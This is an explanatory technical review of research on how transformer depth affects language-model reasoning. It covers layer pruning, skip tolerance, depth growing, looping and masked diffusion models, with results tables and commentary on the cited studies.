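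The effect of removing one layer is less clear. The paper's introduction describes a collapse on AIME24, but in its tests of reasoning length, Qwen3-8B without one layer still improved with more tokens. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. A second model, s1.1-7B, was more fragile. In one example with a layer removed, it found the right prime number but then repeated the same statement about divisibility instead of finishing the problem.

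Removing a layer may hurt long answers more than short ones because errors accumulate. If the missing layer makes each reasoning step fail 1% of the time, a one-step answer is right 99% of the time, but a 200-step answer is right only 13% of the time.

However, accumulation cannot be the whole explanation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested models on arithmetic problems such as "(7 + 5) − 6" and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing a quarter of the layers from three models reduced average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%. Fine-tuning on answers generated by the intact models raised it to 51.1%.

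After the same kind of fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B kept nearly 90% of its accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63% of its performance on tasks that required a written answer. Guessing explains part of this gap, because random answers would score about 32% on average across the seven benchmarks but almost nothing on maths problems with free-form answers. A model that falls from 70% to 63% on the benchmarks keeps 90% of its accuracy but 82% of its margin over guessing.

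Shrestha and colleagues then made recovery easier by updating all the weights on GSM8K training problems and testing on GSM8K itself:

| Model | Intact | Pruned | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

The Qwen result also helps in comparing Qwen with LLaDA. Goel and colleagues saw Qwen's accuracy collapse from an unusually low 62%. Here it collapses from a normal starting accuracy, so the low baseline probably does not explain the collapse, although the two studies removed different layers.

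More training may restore more of the lost ability. Minitron is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's accuracy. Minitron's developers reported better results after additional training on maths, code and instructions.

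Shrestha and colleagues also removed one layer at a time. Some removals sharply reduced accuracy on maths or programming but hardly affected summaries. Without layer 23, for example, Qwen2.5-7B often failed to close parentheses when writing code.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

These tasks differ in content as well as format. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by scoring the same MMLU questions in several ways while removing layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Only the earliest layers mattered much when scoring compared the probabilities of the given options. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and late layers also did substantial damage. A multiple-choice score can therefore understate a layer's importance.

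One explanation is that the damaged model still ranks the right answer highly, but not first. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested this by setting half of Qwen3-8B's weights to zero, which is a different kind of damage from removing layers. They selected questions that the intact model could answer both by picking an option and by writing the answer. For 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. In these cases, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5.

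The pruned model could still produce most of those answers when sampled repeatedly. Pruning reduced accuracy across all languages from 46.9% to 37.8% when the most likely token was taken each time, but the chance that at least one of ten random samples was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

Shrestha and colleagues interpret their arithmetic results as a loss of ability, but the results might partly reflect the same demotion. They counted a sum as correct only if the right digit ranked first. The right digit's probability also fell, but that does not show how far its rank dropped. If it usually came second, the missing layers had contributed more to choosing between close candidates than to calculating.

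### Skip tolerance is not a measure of ability

How much accuracy a model keeps when several of its layers are skipped does not, as a general rule, show how capable it is. A model that keeps most of its accuracy could plausibly be weak, because it never learned to use those layers, or strong, because it has capacity to spare. LLaDA and the instruction-tuned Dream solve almost the same share of GSM8K problems when intact (79% and 80%), but with six layers skipped, LLaDA keeps 94% of its accuracy and Dream keeps 4%.

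A model can even tolerate skipped layers because its training failed. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with different amounts of weight decay and averaged the effects of skipping each layer on later layers. The average was 0.31 for the best model, which had a perplexity of 14.8, but only 0.03 for a model with extreme weight decay, which had a perplexity of 773. The second model's layers hardly depended on one another because it had learned very little.

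A model can be less tolerant of skipped layers and still reason better. In *depth growing*, researchers train a shallow model and repeatedly insert copies of its middle layers until it reaches full size. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that grown models reasoned better than a standard model when intact, but lost more accuracy when researchers skipped late layers. But the grown models were more tolerant when researchers swapped whole blocks of layers, so a single tolerance score would hide how the two tests differ.

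Developers can also train a model to tolerate the removal of layers. LayerDrop, a method from 2019, does this by randomly omitting layers during training. High tolerance in such a model reflects how it was trained and is weak evidence of how difficult a problem it can solve.

### Is refining predictions wasted work?

Csordás and colleagues give the main argument for calling late layers wasteful. Most tasks depend only on the few most likely tokens, so it seems inefficient to spend half of a network matching the exact probabilities of all tokens rather than combining information into new results.

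Yet deeper models score better. The same researchers took 132 base models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and fitted a linear regression to predict performance from depth, residual stream width and MLP width. Depth was a significant predictor (p < 0.0001), even when they accounted for model family.

This shows that depth is correlated with better performance, but not that late layers cause it. The regression does not control for the amount or quality of training data, and developers often give their deepest models the most training. A small p-value also does not measure how large the benefit is.

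Muhtar and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained models of the same width, with 12 to 32 layers, from scratch. They then replaced layers one at a time with the linear map that best imitated each, and called a layer effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Other layers | Perplexity | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
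| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 0 | 13.72 | 30.9% |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 3 | 13.65 | 31.7% |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 9 | 13.53 | 32.6% |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 14 | 13.47 | 34.2% |

The deepest model has 14 layers that fail the test but is still the best of the four at predicting text and on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. The gains are small for a model with 2.5 times as many parameters. The exact layer counts are also uncertain, because the paper's text gives the 12-layer model a usefulness score of 0.75, which does not match 12 effective layers out of 12.

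Similar layers can still help by averaging out one another's errors. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the depth-dependent part of the loss is inversely proportional to the number of layers, and suggests that this averaging is the probable reason. If that part were 0.24 at 12 layers, it would be 0.12 at 24 and 0.06 at 48. Going from 24 to 48 layers would therefore reduce the loss by half as much as going from 12 to 24. Like Csordás and colleagues, the paper describes this as an inefficient use of depth and suggests that a different architecture might do better.

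Small adjustments also determine which token ranks first. Wen and colleagues' pruned model often failed because the right token had dropped to third or fourth. Song and colleagues found that removing layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, lowered GSM8K accuracy by more than 50 points. Removing certain single attention heads in that layer lowered accuracy by about as much.

Tests that skip layers on a fixed text miss one way that late layers influence later tokens. When a model generates text, each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. If a late layer changes "32 × 6 = 192" to "32 × 6 = 364", the rest of the calculation will be wrong, even if the layer directly affects only its own position and no later position uses its output through attention.

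Accurate probabilities are useful in themselves when a program samples several answers or uses the model's confidence to decide whether to trust it. However, *temperature scaling* can make probabilities more accurate without using any layers. It divides all the logits by one number, T, and a T above 1 makes an overconfident model less certain. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) cut layers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found that the best T for general text rose from 1.03 to as much as 1.91. With two candidate tokens, a T of 1.91 turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into 76% and 24%.

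This correction removed 16.5% of the apparent damage from cutting layers, so one adjustable number can make up for a small part of what the missing layers contributed.

### Training models to use their late layers

If weak late layers hold models back, training methods that strengthen them should produce better models. Sun and colleagues proposed one such method, *LayerNorm Scaling*, in their paper on the curse of depth. According to the formula in *IMU-1* (2026), it multiplies the output of each normalisation step in layer l by 1/√l, so in layer 16 that output is a quarter of its usual size. This limits the growth of the residual stream.

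*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* compared this method with two ways of growing a model. MIDAS copies the middle block of four layers at each stage, while LIDAS copies the four layers around the exact middle. The table gives results for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 400 billion tokens. "Primitives" are short artificial reasoning tasks, such as tracking the values of variables.

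| Training method | Validation loss | HellaSwag | Maths word problems | Primitives | Depth score compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 | 46.3% | 13.8% | 34.8% | |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 45.4% | 11.0% | 44.4% | lower |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 46.2% | 16.1% | 40.9% | higher |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 46.3% | 18.6% | 47.3% | higher |

The grown models use their late layers more and reason better, with almost no change in validation loss. The standard model reached its final accuracy on one primitive by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising through the last layer. Growing also made training 29% faster, because the model was shallow for part of the run.

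LayerNorm Scaling, however, improved accuracy on the primitives by almost ten points while lowering the depth score, so a model can get better at these tasks without relying more on its late layers. It did worse than standard training on maths word problems. MIDAS does not always improve accuracy on the primitives. In the smaller 360-million-parameter models, it scored 28.2%, slightly below the standard model's 30.1%.

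Growing a model changes more than how it uses its late layers. The inserted layers start as copies of existing ones, which may encourage the model to repeat the same operation several times. The gains in reasoning could come from this repetition rather than from the higher depth score.

A remedy may also work only within a certain range of depths. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers. Validation loss got worse beyond 96 layers with LayerNorm Scaling, but kept improving up to 256 layers with ordinary pre-layer normalisation.

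Muhtar and colleagues tried to strengthen late layers through *sparsity*, their term for anything that reduces the number of interacting values. It includes weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero, and longer training texts, which concentrate attention on a smaller share of the tokens. They also used grouped-query attention, where several attention heads share keys and values, and mixture-of-experts layers. They combined these changes step by step in a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is averaged over ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.

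| Model | Accuracy | Share of useful layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 39.5% | 0.75 |
| 32 layers | 39.0% | 0.53 |
| 32 layers, longer texts | 40.0% | 0.59 |
| The same, with more weight decay | 41.4% | 0.63 |
| The same, with shared keys and experts | 44.1% | 0.75 |

Accuracy and depth usage rise together here, but each ingredient could also improve a model for other reasons. In a separate test, a mixture-of-experts model had better perplexity and a larger share of useful layers than a standard model that used as many parameters per token, but it also had about seven times as many parameters in total. More sparsity did not always improve perplexity. Increasing the length of training texts from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens further reduced the growth of the residual stream but raised perplexity from 14.5 to 16.3.

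### Would a shallower model do as well?

Whether a deeper model scores higher depends on whether the models being compared have the same width or the same number of parameters. At equal width, Muhtar and colleagues' 32-layer model beat their shallower ones. When they instead fixed the parameter count at 1.2 billion, which makes deeper models narrower, the 16-layer model scored half a point higher than the plain 32-layer one.

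The amount of data matters too. In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained models on about ten passes through only 100 million words. They tested grammar with BLiMP, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. Models with 12, 24 and 48 layers scored 75.2%, 73.8% and 70.8%, although training loss fell with depth, from 1.88 to 1.26, in the runs where the researchers compared it. The deeper models used their extra layers to fit the training text more closely, and probably overfit it.

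*Looping* runs the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. A 12-layer model that ran its layers four times scored 76.2%, 5.4 points above the 48-layer model with the same computation per token but less than one point above the ordinary 12-layer model. With three runs of each, that smaller difference could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding separate layers when data is scarce, but weak evidence that the additional computation helps.

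For larger training sets, *From Growing to Looping* (2026) combined the two methods by growing a model first and then looping its middle layers in the final phase of training. With equal data and inference compute, this combination gave the best reasoning results of the methods compared.

### Repeated passes as extra depth

A diffusion model runs all its layers at every denoising step, so it can do more sequential computation than its layer count suggests. LLaDA has 32 layers, and Goel and colleagues ran it for 32 denoising steps, which allows up to 1,024 sequential layer computations to complete an answer. An autoregressive model runs all its layers once per token, so the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B performs 2,800 sequential layer computations to write 100 tokens.

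These passes are not equivalent to one very deep network. Without caching, a masked diffusion model discards its activations after each step and keeps only the tokens it has revealed. If it reveals nothing, the next pass has the same input and produces the same predictions. Csordás and colleagues describe written reasoning in autoregressive models as a way to get around the fixed depth of a single pass, but it has a similar limit because the intermediate results have to be written out as tokens.

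Deleting a layer affects every forward pass, which fits the finding that removing a few layers damages long reasoning most.

### Loops inside a denoising step

A diffusion model can also repeat its layers before revealing any tokens. In *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models*, Carballo-Castro, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do this and compared the effects of adding loops with those of adding denoising steps.

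They split the error of revealing several tokens at once into two parts. Let p be the true joint distribution of the tokens in a set U, given what is visible, and let p(i) and q(i) be the true and predicted distributions for position i. Then

D(p ‖ product of all q(i)) = [Σ H(p(i)) − H(p)] + Σ D(p(i) ‖ q(i)), with both sums over positions i in U.

H is entropy and D is the KL divergence. The part in brackets is the *dependence error*, which comes from choosing tokens independently when they depend on one another. The last part is the *fidelity error*, which comes from wrong predictions at individual positions.

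Suppose two empty cells in a Sudoku must contain a 1 and a 2, and both orders are valid. A perfect model gives each digit 50% in each cell. If it fills both cells at once, it still writes an invalid pair, 1 and 1 or 2 and 2, half the time. The dependence error is ln 2, or 0.69, and the fidelity error is 0. If the model instead gives the digit 1 a probability of 80% in both cells, the fidelity error is 0.45 and the total is 1.14.

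When the choice of cells is fixed, loops can reduce only the fidelity error, because they improve the predictions without changing which cells the model fills together. Filling one cell at a time removes the dependence error, because the second prediction can take the first digit into account.

The experiments matched this analysis. On Sudokus with several solutions, where the researchers could calculate both errors exactly, five loops reduced the fidelity error by a factor of 6 to 43 compared with one. On ordinary Sudokus, loops helped most when there were few denoising steps:

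| Denoising steps | Valid solutions, one loop | Valid solutions, five loops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.2% | 93.6% |
| 40 | 95.8% | 98.0% |

With five denoising steps, a model that looped six layers five times also beat a model with 30 separate layers, which solved 77.8% of the puzzles. The two models did the same amount of computation, but the looped one had a fifth of the parameters. Part of its advantage may come from training, because its loss covered the predictions after every loop. The gains may also be smaller for ordinary text, since these were small models solving puzzles with strict rules, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

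The Sudoku results suggest that how much depth helps a diffusion model depends on the number of denoising steps. With few steps, each pass has to predict many tokens accurately at once and may need more of the model's layers. Part of LLaDA's tolerance of skipped layers could therefore come from the number of steps used in the test. Repeating the test with 8, 32 and 128 steps would show whether skipping the same layers does more harm when there are fewer steps.

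### Measuring depth in models that loop

Researchers often judge whether a looped model uses its depth by stopping it early and measuring how much the loss rises. Dau and colleagues argue that this test mixes several effects. Stopping early removes computation, but it also makes the layers write to the residual stream fewer times and gives the output head a kind of input it did not receive in training.

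The main test model has 543 million parameters and two blocks of layers, which run for eight steps in total. Stopping after the first step raised the loss by 1.43. As a control, repeating the first step until the model had completed all eight recovered 47.9% of that increase. Using the first block's later steps instead of the repeats made the loss slightly worse (−2.8%), and adding the second block accounted for the remaining 54.8%. Temperature scaling removed 25.6% of the original increase, which overlaps with the other shares.

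Dau and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent benefit of looping within a block does not come from distinct computation. That conclusion may be too strict. All the steps within a block use the same weights, so if each repetition builds on the previous result, repeating the first step is also serial computation. The control shows that making the steps different adds little, but the repetitions themselves may still help.

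The problem with the output head depends on how the model was trained. Huginn, a looped model trained with a varying number of loops, showed almost no sign of this problem. When Dau and colleagues trained a fixed-depth model for another 1,000 steps with varying depth, the share of the difference due to poor calibration fell from 29.9% to 5.1%. Another 1,000 steps at a fixed depth left that share almost unchanged.
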